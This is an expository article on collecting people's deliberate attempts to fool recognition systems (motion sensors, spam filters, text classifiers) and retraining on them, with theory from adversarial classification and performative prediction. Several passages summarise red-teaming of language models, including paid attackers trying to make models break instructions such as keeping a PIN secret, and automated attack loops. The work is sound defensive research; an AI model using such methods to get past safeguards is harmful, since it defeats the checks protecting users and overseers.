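# Collecting deliberate deception to train robust sensing and recognition systems

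## How people deceive recognition systems, and how their attempts are collected

A recognition system is a program that assigns a signal, such as a video frame, a fingerprint scan, a voice recording or a sentence, to a category. Phones use such systems to recognise their owners, insurers to check whether customers exercise, and websites to filter abusive posts. In each case, somebody stands to gain from a wrong answer and may try to cause one. As one defence, engineers ask or pay people to fool the system. They label the successful attempts with the correct answers, add them to the system's training data, and invite people to try again.

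DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested a detector that its Squad X programme was developing to pick out people approaching an infantry squad. For six days Marines walked in front of the detector to train it to recognise people. On the seventh day Phil Root of DARPA challenged them to reach the detector and touch it without being detected. By Root's account, it missed all eight Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and one advanced behind a stripped fir tree. The defence analyst Paul Scharre tells the story in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it.

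This is a second-hand anecdote that Root told to Scharre. Journalists took it from Scharre's book with small changes. In WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023), the six days become a week and the metres become yards. Root managed the programme, according to Army Times' *DARPA program blending robots in the squad to find and destroy threats* (2018), so he was in a position to know. But Task & Purpose gives no figure for how often the detector spotted Marines who simply walked, and Scharre said the result did not show what AI could do by 2023. The story is useful because it illustrates a mechanism that is easy to explain and also appears in much better documented cases.

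### What a classifier learns from honest users

The detector was a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Engineers supply training data, which are inputs labeled with the correct category, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The output depends on features, which are measurable properties of the input. For a phone that tracks walking, these might include the average acceleration, how much it varies and how regularly it repeats. Engineers choose the features in older systems, while neural networks derive them from the raw signal. The classifier usually produces a score, say from 0 to 1, and a decision threshold turns the score into an answer, such as "walking" above 0.5 and "not walking" below it.

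Suppose the training data contain only honest walking and honest sitting. Rhythm separates the two almost perfectly, so a classifier that relies on rhythm will do well in training. Someone can then fool it by sitting on a sofa and shaking the phone in a walking rhythm. The training data had no examples of rhythm without walking, and more honest data would probably not help much, because honest people rarely sit and shake their phones.

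Scharre calls this kind of mismatch distributional shift, meaning that the inputs in use differ from the inputs in training. Shift also happens by accident, when the weather changes or a new phone model comes out. Deception is harder to deal with because the errors are not random. A person who finds an input that fools the system can use it every day and tell others.

### Why a good average can hide an easy target

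The two most important error rates are the false accept rate, which is the share of fakes that a system lets through, and the false reject rate, which is the share of honest inputs that it refuses. If a high score means "accept", raising the threshold lowers the false accept rate but raises the false reject rate, so whoever sets the threshold has to trade one against the other. The US standards institute NIST suggests that a good setting for unlocking a phone might let a random stranger in once in 10,000 times and lock the owner out once in 100,000. Researchers who want a single number often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. It is useful for comparing systems, but few people would run a system at that threshold.

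All of these figures depend on who made the fakes. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), published by the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies fingerprint and face recognition, defines the false accept rate over "zero-effort" impostors, who are strangers presenting their own finger or face. According to the document, this rate gives no information about a dedicated attack. The Alliance's laboratories therefore separately count presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor a fake, such as a mask or a moulded fingerprint. At the strictest certification level for devices, the acceptance limit is 1 in 10,000 for zero-effort impostors and 7 percent for fakes of any one type. A system can thus pass even if a practised forger succeeds 700 times as often as a stranger.

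The same thing can happen inside a single accuracy figure. The counts below are invented, for an app that rewards its users for walking.

| What the user did | Inputs | Classified correctly | Classified wrongly | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walked honestly | 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| Sat honestly | 4,900 | 4,851 | 49 | 1% |
| Sat and shook the phone to fake a walk | 100 | 20 | 80 | 80% |
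| All inputs | 10,000 | 9,821 | 179 | 1.8% |

The app is right 98.2 percent of the time overall, but people who shake the phone fool it 80 percent of the time. Pooling the honest sitters with the cheats gives a false accept rate of 2.6 percent (129 of 5,000), which still looks low. The overall average also holds only while cheating is rare, and such a high success rate gives more people a reason to cheat.

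A real case comes from Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, who built a filter to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Their baseline classifier, the version trained only on ordinary data, missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations in an ordinary test. Contractors who set out to beat it by hand needed 20 minutes on average per success. (The two figures may not describe the same threshold: the ordinary test used a very cautious one, and the interface for collecting attacks used a looser one.)

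Researchers need other measures for deliberate attacks. The fooling rate per attempt, which is the share of tries that succeed, can understate the risk when attackers are free to keep trying. In *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), 127 paid people attacked language models at OpenAI, trying to make them break instructions such as keeping a PIN secret. Against the original model, 1.5 percent of attempts worked, but the attackers made about 33 attempts per task and succeeded at 36.2 percent of the tasks. After the model was trained further, attackers succeeded in 0.4 percent of attempts and at 11.7 percent of tasks, making about 52 attempts per task.

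A formula connects the two kinds of rate. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the original model, this gives about 39 percent, close to what Guo and colleagues observed. For the retrained model, it gives about 19 percent, well above the observed 11.7. I think the most likely explanation for this gap is that attempts are not independent.

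 Some pairings of attacker and task were probably near hopeless from the start and used up many of the tries.

Time per successful attack measures the attacker's effort more directly. In Ziegler and colleagues' work, retraining on deceptive examples raised that time from 20 minutes to 44. The gain is real, but 44 minutes is still little time for anyone with a serious motive.

### The collect-and-retrain loop

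Hugging Face's *How to train your model dynamically using adversarial data* (2022) describes a simple demonstration of this kind of collection. Visitors draw a digit on a web page and try to make a classifier misread it, by using odd handwriting or writing at the edge of the canvas. The page saves the drawings that succeed, retrains the classifier once enough have accumulated, and repeats the process. Each saved drawing is a deceptive example, which is an input that a person produced to make the system give a wrong answer, stored with its correct label. Asking or paying people for such inputs is called elicitation.

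Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected sentences meant to fool a text classifier over three rounds. The classifier read a short passage and a sentence, and judged whether the passage made the sentence definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A paid writer received a passage and one of the three labels, and had to write a sentence that deserved that label but that the model would misjudge. After each try, the writer saw the probability the model gave each label. The writer could try up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Other people checked the sentences that fooled the model, and the researchers then trained the next round's model on the old and new data together.

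Each step of the loop involves a choice, starting with the task, because it limits what the loop can find. If the instructions require people to stay seated, nobody will discover a way to cheat while standing. Small changes in the wording of the instructions matter too. In *Dynabench*, a platform for this kind of collection, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked some workers to invent sentences that would fool a classifier that labels reviews positive or negative, and others to edit a real review. The workers who edited reviews produced more varied language.

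Feedback helps people find successful deceptions faster. Saeb, Körding and Mohr (2015), in *Making Activity Recognition Robust against Deceptive Behavior*, used a simple beep as feedback for people trying to cheat a phone's motion sensors. Ziegler and colleagues highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements, which cut the time per successful attack on the baseline classifier from 20 minutes to 13. Detailed feedback yields more examples for the money, but it may also steer people towards attacks that a real cheat, who sees only "accepted" or "refused", would seldom find.

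How hard people try and what they attempt depend on the reward. Nie and colleagues raised pay as the rounds grew harder and added a bonus for each confirmed success. With a flat bonus, however, a worker who has one good trick can earn the bonus repeatedly. Guo and colleagues instead put $30 per attacker into a pot for each combination of model and task type, usually $510 in all, and split it among those who succeeded. Each winner therefore earned more on hard targets, and attackers who shared their tricks earned less.

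Checking the true label is tedious but very important. In the first round of Nie and colleagues, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7 percent of examples, but only 18.3 percent of all examples both fooled the model and had the writer's label confirmed by other people. In the second round the figures were 16.6 and 8.1 percent, so about half of the apparent successes failed the check. Without it, many of these examples would have trained the model to give wrong answers. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, hid the writer's label from at least three checkers, barred writers from checking, and paid the bonus only if the example passed. The problem mostly disappears with a motion sensor, because an experimenter can see whether the person is sitting.

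Kiela and colleagues recommend retraining on a mix of deceptive examples and ordinary data, since a model trained on deceptive examples alone can get worse at ordinary inputs. They also advise testing each new model on examples from all earlier rounds, in case it can no longer handle old tricks.

Fooling a model can get harder when it is updated between rounds. Wallace and colleagues ran 20 rounds with a fixed model and 20 with an updated one. Workers fooled the fixed model at a roughly constant rate, but their success rate against the updated one fell. An updated model forces people to look for new ways to fool it, so they act more like an adaptive attacker, who changes method in response to the current system. Nie and colleagues also saw the confirmed fooling rate fall, from 18.3 percent in the first round to 8.1 percent in the second, while the average time per confirmed success rose from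 199 seconds to 355. These changes can't be attributed to retraining alone, because they also switched to a more powerful type of model between those rounds.

Experimenters use different rules for when to stop collecting, and each rule supports a different conclusion. Wallace and colleagues stopped when accuracy on validation data, examples set aside from training, began to level off, which suggests that more data like it would add little. Others stop when their participants can no longer deceive the system, which shows only what those participants could do with the pay and time they were given. Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test set alone, to check whether what the model learned carried over to new people or only reflected the habits of its regular attackers.

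The choice often depends first on cost. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of a deceptive example in the Nie data at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for examples in two comparable ordinary datasets. They expected the cost to rise as models improved.

Since then, researchers have automated part of the attacker's work. Guo and colleagues used people to test their model but trained it on attacks from another language model, which proposed messages and revised them based on whether they worked. *ReSI* (2026) describes a loop that draws on a changing pool of attack methods and keeps only the attacks that produce an unsafe answer. Human-written material remains in use. One of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) described combining it with machine-generated material, using machines to cover a broad range of topics and people for subtlety.

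### Three methods that resemble it

Ordinary data augmentation also enlarges the training data, by rotating images, adding noise to recordings or rewording sentences. It usually starts from honest examples and does not target the current model's failures. Rotating pictures of walking Marines, for example, would be unlikely to produce a picture of one hidden under a cardboard box. Augmentation can also be applied to deceptive examples. Ziegler and colleagues had a language model, GPT-3, paraphrase attacks that people had written, and kept the paraphrases that their classifier let through. Human labellers then judged only 21 percent of the 12,514 paraphrases in the training set to be injurious. The automatic rewording had often changed the meaning, which is another reason to check labels.

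Security testers have people attack a system, but they may use the results only to score it. In *Improving the Security and QoE in Mobile Devices*, five people who did not know how a phone's owner behaved each used the phone for ten minutes, and the system flagged 49 of their 50 attempts as anomalous at a fixed threshold. Such a test becomes part of a collect-and-retrain loop only if developers add the successful attempts to the training data and people then attack the retrained system.

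Training on deception collected from people is easily confused with training on computed perturbations, because researchers call both "adversarial training". In the computed version, an algorithm takes an ordinary input *x*, typically an image, and searches for the small change *δ*, with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*, that most increases the model's error. The model then trains on *x* + *δ* with the label of *x*. No person has to check that label, because a change too small to notice should not alter what the input shows. The algorithm can produce a new attack for every training example at every step, and the precise limit on *δ* makes some mathematical guarantees possible.

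People who cheat don't have to keep their changes small. A Marine under a box differs from a walking Marine in nearly every pixel that matters, which is far more than a small *ε* allows. Ziegler and colleagues therefore let attacks differ from existing text by any amount. The drawback is that someone must think of each new kind of attack, carry it out and confirm what it really was, and nobody can list the remaining kinds in advance.

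## What theory says about retraining against an opponent who responds

### Classification as a game

When engineers change a classifier, people trying to fool it change what they do, so each version affects the data the next one receives. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled this as a two-player game in which a defender chooses a classifier and an attacker then alters malicious inputs so that they are classified as innocent. Their test case was spam, and the table gives their symbols in slightly simplified form.

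| Symbol | Meaning | In the spam experiments |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | An input, described by its features | A message, described by its words |
| *y* | The true class: + for malicious, − for innocent | Spam or legitimate mail |
| *C*(*x*) | The class that the classifier assigns | Block or deliver |
| *A*(*x*) | The input after the attacker has altered it | Spam with extra words |
| *W*(*x*, *x*′) | The attacker's cost of changing *x* into *x*′ | 1 per added word |
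| *V*(*x*) | The defender's cost of measuring the features | Close to zero |
| *a*(*C*, *y*) | The attacker's gain from an answer | 20 for each spam message delivered |
| *d*(*C*, *y*) | The defender's gain from an answer | 1 if correct, −1 for missed spam, −10 or worse for blocked legitimate mail |

Each player tries to maximise an average over all inputs:

- Defender: average of *d*(*C*(*A*(*x*)), *y*) − *V*(*x*)
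- Attacker: average of *a*(*C*(*A*(*x*)), *y*) − *W*(*x*, *A*(*x*))

The attacker's costs limit how far a disguise can go. A spammer gains nothing from a message so altered that it no longer sells the product. In the simplest version, the filter adds up a score for the words in a message, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of ordinary mail, and blocks the message if the total is above zero. The spammer can only add words. Suppose each added word costs the spammer 1 and lowers the score by 0.5, and getting a message through is worth 20. A message that scores 6 needs 12 extra words, so the spammer adds them. A message that scores 12 needs 24, which would cost more than the spammer would gain.

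A defender who knows these costs can work out which messages the spammer will alter, and how. For each incoming message *x*′, Dalvi and colleagues' filter estimates how often altered spam will look exactly like it:

*P*ₐ(*x*′ | +) = the sum of *P*(*x* | +) over all spam messages *x* for which *A*(*x*) = *x*′

Here *P*(*x* | +) is the share of unaltered spam that looks like *x*. The filter compares the result with how often legitimate mail looks like *x*′. In a collection of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages, an ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages when they were unaltered and all 481 when the spammer could add words. The filter that accounted for the spammer's changes missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the filter that accounted for the changes missed 164.

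These gains are large, but the simulated spammer behaved exactly as the defender assumed. The simulated spammer also knows the filter perfectly, which Lowd and Meek call unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. They show how an attacker can reverse-engineer simple filters well enough to beat them, so keeping a filter secret may not protect it for long. Secrecy can even hurt the defender. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) reviews work on strategic classification, the theory of how people adjust their features to get a favourable decision. It describes a study of the "price of opacity" by Ghalme and colleagues and a finding by Cohen and colleagues that releasing partial information about a classifier can improve its accuracy.

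Dalvi and colleagues also let the two players keep responding to each other, and the word-adding version of the game never settled. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail. Once the filter had trained on those messages, it stopped counting the words as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammer dropped them. With the words gone from spam, the next filter counted them as legitimate again, and the spammer went back to using them. The filter's average payoff alternated between two values. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) proves that training against computed perturbations can also fail to settle, even for a simple linear classifier. That game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone, but players who take turns responding may not reach it.

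The spam cycle depends on each new filter learning only from the latest messages. Nie and colleagues avoided this particular problem by training each new text classifier on the examples from all rounds.

### Why collected fakes only approximate the worst case

A simpler version of the game gives the attacker exactly what the defender loses, and replaces the attacker's costs with a fixed set of possible attacks. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define the error rate that results when the attacker picks the worst attack for each input. The defender's aim is then a "min-max" problem:

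minimise over *θ*: E[ max over *z* in *S*(*x*) of *L*(*f*(*z*; *θ*), *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the numbers that training adjusts, and *f*(*z*; *θ*) is the classifier's answer to input *z*. *S*(*x*) is the set of inputs the attacker could present in place of *x*, *L* is the loss, which grows as the answer gets worse, and E is the average over inputs and their true classes. The inner maximum represents the attacker's best choice against this particular classifier, and the outer minimum represents the defender's choice, made knowing that the attacker will respond.

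Nobody can usually compute the inner maximum, so engineers replace it with the best attack that some procedure finds. In a collect-and-retrain loop, that procedure is a group of people. Call the fakes they produce *K*(*x*). These are only some of the possible attacks, so

max over *K*(*x*) of *L* ≤ max over *S*(*x*) of *L*

and the loss on collected fakes can never exceed the loss against an attacker who is free to try anything. Suppose participants fake walking by shaking the phone or by rocking in a chair, and the retrained classifier has losses of 0.1 and 0.2 on these tricks. If it has a loss of 0.9 on a phone tied to a ceiling fan, which nobody tried, the collected data give 0.2 where the true maximum is 0.9.

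Retraining also moves the maximum. It lowers the loss on the fakes in *K*(*x*), after which the worst remaining attack is often something else, so fakes collected against an old model gradually become a poorer stand-in for the worst case. This is the theoretical reason for collecting again after each retraining. Participants can also err in the other direction, if a generous bonus leads them to produce fakes too elaborate to be worth a real cheat's time. These fakes lie outside *S*(*x*), and training on them may reduce accuracy without improving security.

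### Retraining against a modelled attacker

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, showed what repeated retraining can guarantee. Their method needs an attack model, which is a rule that takes a classifier and a malicious input and returns the disguise an attacker would use. It works with any training procedure:

1. Train a classifier on the current data.
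2. For each malicious input in the original data, ask the attack model for its disguise against that classifier.
3. Add every disguise that is not yet in the data, labeled as malicious, and keep all the earlier ones.
4. Repeat until the attack model produces nothing new.

If the number of possible disguises is finite, the process must end. In Li and colleagues' experiments it took between 5 and 20 rounds.

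Let *R*(*θ*) be the total loss under attack, which adds the loss on honest inputs to the loss on each malicious input in its current disguise. Let *T*(*θ*) be the training loss in the last round, on the honest inputs, the original malicious ones and all the stored disguises. (Both may include the same penalty for large parameters.) For the final classifier *θ*\*,

lowest possible *R* ≤ *R*(*θ*\*) ≤ *T*(*θ*\*)

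The first inequality holds by definition. The second holds because the process stopped only once the attack model produced nothing new, so its disguise for each malicious input is already in the training data. *T* therefore includes the loss on that disguise, plus the losses on older ones, and losses are never negative. If one spam message has three stored versions with losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, it contributes 0.6 to *T*, while the attacker can cause a loss of 0.3 at most. Ordinary training minimises *T*, which lowers an upper bound on the loss that attacks can cause.

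If the classifier can't fit the stored disguises, *T* stays high and the ceiling is too high to be of much use. The result also covers only the malicious inputs in the training data, not new ones. Li and colleagues point out that the guarantee disappears if engineers delete old disguises or give them less weight to restore the original balance of malicious and innocent examples, which is tempting after several rounds.

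The most important assumption is that the attack model is right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bound no longer applies to real attackers who find better disguises. Small mistakes may not matter much, since their retrained spam filters still performed well when the defender assumed the wrong formula for the attacker's costs. But missing a whole kind of attack is a much more serious error.

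Li and colleagues also tried an attack model based on people. In an earlier experiment, participants had edited ten spam and phishing emails to get them past a filter, and researchers had fitted a model to their behaviour. Retraining a filter on disguises from this model made it clearly better at catching the participants' actual emails. However, the participants had written those emails to beat the earlier filter, so the test doesn't show how well people would do against the retrained one. The participants were much weaker attackers than the optimisation algorithms in the rest of the study, which suggests that computed attacks can exaggerate the risk from ordinary people.

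### How many attacks succeed before the classifier has learned

A defender without an attack model can still learn from the attacks that succeed. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, analysed a setting close to the collect-and-retrain loop. The attacker knows the current classifier and presents disguised inputs. Whenever one fools the classifier, the defender sees it and its true label, then updates the classifier. The defender knows nothing in advance about which disguises are possible and wants to limit the total number of successful attacks.

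Suppose the correct rule is one of 1,000 candidate cut-offs on a sensor reading. The defender answers each input by a majority vote of the candidates that fit everything seen so far. Every successful attack rules out that majority, which is at least half of the remaining candidates. After nine successes at most one candidate is left, so no attacker can succeed more than nine times. Montasser and colleagues prove a general version in which the limit is the Littlestone dimension, a measure of how many mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner for a given family of classifiers.

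For realistic systems, the limit may be very large or may not exist. If the cut-off can be any real number, an attacker can force any number of mistakes. A neural network with a million adjustable 32-bit numbers has a finite limit, but the halving argument puts it at 32 million successful attacks. The result also requires that some classifier in the family classifies every possible disguise correctly and that the labels are correct, so it does not cover poisoning, in which contributors deliberately submit harmful training data.

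Montasser and colleagues' limit on the attacker's successes applies only while the defender keeps updating the classifier. Once training stops, they can guarantee a low error rate only against a "stationary" attacker, meaning one who doesn't learn or change. An adaptive attacker who studies the finished classifier may do much better than the participants who helped to train it.

Retraining may not be enough if the people being classified are still learning how to respond. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who work out their response by trial and error instead of immediately choosing the best one. Under one definition of such learning, the decision-maker can make infinitely many mistakes even though a perfect classifier exists.

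In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked how much each extra round helps when training is imperfect. In their model, every training run leaves an error rate of up to *r* on the data it uses. People then sample evenly from all the model's errors, and the next round trains on an equal mixture of the original data and the errors collected so far. The final prediction is a vote among the models from all rounds.

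The first three rounds help a great deal. Take *r* = 1 percent, and suppose that the original data represent the inputs that matter. The first model is wrong on at most 1 percent of these. In the second round, the errors of the first model make up half the training data, so the second model can be wrong on at most 2 percent of them. It can also be wrong on at most 2 percent of the original data. In the third round each of the three parts has a weight of one third, so the third model is wrong on at most 3 percent of any part. The vote fails only where at least two models are wrong:

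- First and second: 1% × 2% = 0.02%
- First and third: 1% × 3% = 0.03%
- Second and third: 2% × 3% = 0.06%

The total is at most 0.11 percent, about a ninth of the original error.

After that, progress can stall. As batches accumulate, each has less weight in the mixture. With more than 100 equal parts, a model could misclassify an entire old batch and still meet the 1 percent target. Shirali and colleagues prove that the error can stay above *r*²/8 no matter how many rounds follow or how the defender weights the data. For *r* = 1 percent, that is 0.00125 percent. The gap between 0.11 percent and 0.00125 percent leaves some room for later rounds to help, but they aren't guaranteed to. In 100 simulated runs on a set of small photographs and 50 on a set of sentence pairs, the error stopped falling before it reached zero, although a perfect classifier existed in both cases.

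The model favours the defender by assuming that participants sample evenly from all of a classifier's errors, when real participants find only the ones that occur to them. It also measures success on a fixed set of inputs, whereas an attacker can shift towards whatever errors remain.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied retraining when the data react to the model, and strategic cheating is one of their cases. They write *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters *θ* is in use. Retraining picks the next parameters to minimise the average loss on data from the current model:

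*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimises the average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) over *z* from *D*(*θ*ₜ)

Here *t* counts the rounds, *z* is a data point together with its outcome, and *ℓ* is the loss. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Whether the process gets there depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, *e*, measures how strongly people react. If the parameters move by a distance *m*, the data distribution moves by at most *e* × *m*. (The distance between two distributions is the average distance one would have to shift the data to turn one into the other.)
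- Strong convexity, *γ*, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The curve must be at least as steep as a parabola with second derivative *γ*.
- Smoothness, *β*, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, per unit of change in the parameters or in the data.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if

*e* < *γ* / *β*

If the model moves by *m*, the data move by at most *e* × *m*, which changes the slope of the loss by at most *βem*. Since the loss has a curvature of at least *γ*, its minimum moves by at most *βem*/*γ*. If *βe*/*γ* is below 1, each adjustment is smaller than the one before, and retraining settles.

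Suppose the walking app accepts any input whose shaking strength is above a cut-off, and cheats shake harder when the cut-off rises. Each round, the engineers reset the cut-off to the mean strength of the latest fakes, which is 10 plus *e* times the old cut-off. The mean minimises the average squared distance between the cut-off and the strengths of the fakes. For this loss, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so the condition is *e* < 1.

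| Round | Cut-off if *e* = 0.5 | Cut-off if *e* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 22 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 99.3 |

With *e* = 0.5, the cut-off approaches 20. At that point the mean of the fakes is 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so retraining changes nothing. With *e* = 1.2, the cut-off grows without limit because the cheats respond to each increase with a larger one. In reality their arms would eventually tire, but the cut-off might well exclude honest walkers first.

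The cut-off of 20 is stable, but it lies at the mean of the fakes, so half of them still get through if their strengths are spread symmetrically. The engineers could instead set the cut-off 8 units above the mean. With *e* = 0.5, retraining then settles at a cut-off of 36, where the fakes average 28. If the strengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, about 2 percent of fakes now pass. But if honest walkers average 40 with the same spread, the app refuses 16 percent of them. Whether retraining converges depends on how people react, while the error rates depend on how far above the mean the engineers set the cut-off and how much the fakes differ from honest inputs.

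Perdomo and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might produce data that are easier to classify. They prove that a stable model is close to the model with the lowest loss after people have reacted, provided the reaction is weak and the loss is well behaved. According to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), the defender can search directly for this lowest-loss model if *e* is below half of *γ*/*β* and the data meet a further condition.

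The convergence condition may not hold for actual recognition systems. The loss of a neural network is not strongly convex in general, and Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is missing. The sensitivity assumption is also questionable for cheats. It requires that a small change to the model produce only a small change in behaviour, but someone whose trick stops working may switch to a completely different one. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the data jump from one value to another as the model crosses a threshold, and retraining alternates between two models forever, much like the spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of loan applicants who adjust three of ten features, retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly to the model, but did not settle when they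 reacted strongly.

The theorem is therefore more useful as a guide to what to measure than as a guarantee. If engineers raise the cut-off by 10 and the fakes get stronger by 5 on average, *e* is about 0.5. If the fakes get stronger by 12 instead, more retraining of the same kind will make things worse.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the condition for cases where only part of the data responds to the model. If a share *α* does not respond, the condition becomes (1 − *α*)*e* < *γ*/*β*. Suppose that a quarter of the cheats in the example with *e* = 1.2 ignore the cut-off and always shake with a mean strength of 10. The overall mean is then 10 plus 0.9 times the cut-off, so the process settles, but only when the cut-off reaches 100.

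Keeping old data can also help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that retraining on data from several earlier rounds can converge faster than any method in a broad class that uses only the latest round. This fits the advice to keep old fakes, but keeping them does not ensure convergence when the opponent reacts strongly. If the engineers in the example set the cut-off to the mean of all fakes so far, the cut-off still grows without limit when *e* = 1.2, though much more slowly. It reaches about 115 after 100 rounds, a level that the original rule passes in the sixth.

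The timing of updates also matters. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes work that separates "greedy" deployment, which releases a new model after every small update, from "lazy" deployment, which makes several updates before each release. It also cites a finding by Zrnic and colleagues that retraining can become more stable if the model and the population change at clearly different speeds. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) proves that retraining on the worst points within a certain distance of the latest data also converges. A defender could use this method to prepare for attackers slightly better than the participants, although a completely new trick may lie far outside that distance.

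### Fakes that match honest data

All these results assume that a good classifier exists, but sometimes none does because the sensor records the same thing for a fake as for an honest input. For example, someone who wants credit for walking can hand their phone to a friend who goes for a walk. The correct label is "the owner did not walk", but the acceleration data come from a real walk.

For any given reading, a classifier that accepts lets through the fakes that produce it, and a classifier that refuses turns away the honest users who produce it. If *P*ₐ(*x*) is the share of fakes with reading *x* and *P*ₕ(*x*) the share of honest inputs with that reading, then

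false accept rate + false reject rate ≥ the sum over all *x* of the smaller of *P*ₐ(*x*) and *P*ₕ(*x*)

The right-hand side measures how much the two distributions overlap. If the overlap is 30 percent and the app may refuse only 1 percent of honest walkers, at least 29 percent of fakes will pass. More examples and more rounds can't change this. If the overlap is complete, the best possible decision depends only on how common cheating is and how harmful each kind of error would be.

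Collecting more of these fakes can do harm. When identical readings have opposite labels, the effect on training is the same as if the labels were random. Shirali and colleagues prove that if the share of randomly labeled inputs is larger than the error rate of training, the loop concentrates on them, because every model gets many of them wrong and people keep reporting the errors. Much of the training data then consists of cases that nobody could classify, and the model may get worse at the rest. A team whose success rate stalls should therefore check whether the remaining fakes differ from honest inputs at all before paying for another round.

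A different sensor may separate cases that the first one could not. A heart-rate monitor could distinguish the owner from the friend, but not if the friend wears the monitor too. Dalvi and colleagues' game suggests another solution because it accounts for the effort of cheating. If the easiest way to fake a walk perfectly is to go for a walk, the cheat gains nothing by faking it, and the defender can tolerate the overlap. Whether cheating is worthwhile then depends on how much effort a convincing fake takes compared with the reward.

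### Resisting one attack can weaken the defence against another

Even when a classifier could resist each attack separately, it may be unable to resist all of them together. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a simple artificial task with two kinds of feature. One strong feature usually equals the true class, +1 or −1. The many weak features each lean only slightly towards it, so they are informative only when added up.

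A classifier that relies on the strong feature withstands small nudges to all the features, but an attacker can defeat it with one large change to that feature. Adding up the weak features instead limits the effect of one large change, but small nudges to all of them together can then reverse the sum. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for suitable attack sizes, every classifier's error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least 50 percent, which is no better than giving the same answer every time.

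The conflict was milder in their 2019 experiments. On a standard set of small photographs, a network trained against slight changes to every pixel classified 71.0 percent of images correctly under that attack. Its accuracy fell to 16.4 percent when the attacker could choose, for each image, between that attack and larger changes concentrated on fewer pixels. A network trained on both attacks reached 61.1 percent against the same choice. This was almost 45 percentage points better than the network trained on one attack, and about five points below the 66.2 percent that could have been reached if the two defences did not conflict.

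These figures support collecting as many kinds of deception as possible and accepting a small loss on each. But they come from computed perturbations, and the theorem concerns an artificial task that Tramèr and Boneh built, so the size of the conflict for masks or shaken phones has to be measured.

Combined attacks are a further problem. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network that reads handwritten digits against both pixel changes and small rotations and shifts. It classified 83.8 percent of digits correctly when the attacker could use either, but only 62.6 percent when the attacker could blend weaker versions of the two. People routinely combine tricks, so a training set with many examples of each trick alone may still not cover the combinations.

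### Attacks that nobody collected

Just as a good average hid the people who shook their phones, it can hide a kind of fake that nobody collected. Suppose that 90 percent of the fakes in a test set are of kinds that appeared in training, and the system catches 95 percent of them. The remaining 10 percent are unseen attacks, of which it catches 40 percent. The average detection rate is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

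An attacker who picks the unseen kind still succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries three times will succeed at least once 94 percent of the time.

The difference comes from who chooses the mixture. The weights of 90 and 10 percent reflect what the test set's builders happened to include. Tramèr and Boneh similarly distinguish the average error over several kinds of attack from the error when the attacker picks the worst kind for each input, and they consider the second more natural for security. Improving detection of the known kinds from 95 to 100 percent would raise the average to 94 percent but not change this attacker's chances.

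An evaluator can estimate a system's weakness against new kinds of fake by leaving one known kind out of training and then testing on it, as some blind tests of face and fingerprint systems do. If the omitted kind resembles the others, the test probably understates the weakness, because someone inventing a new attack has good reason to look for one unlike those already known.

Once a new kind of attack appears, the defender can add it to the training data. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies how to do this for a model already in use. The update should be quick, so that attackers have less time to exploit the weakness, and it should preserve resistance to older attacks. When people must collect the new fakes, that time includes a full round of collection and retraining.

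## Experiments in which people repeatedly cheat a motion-sensing classifier

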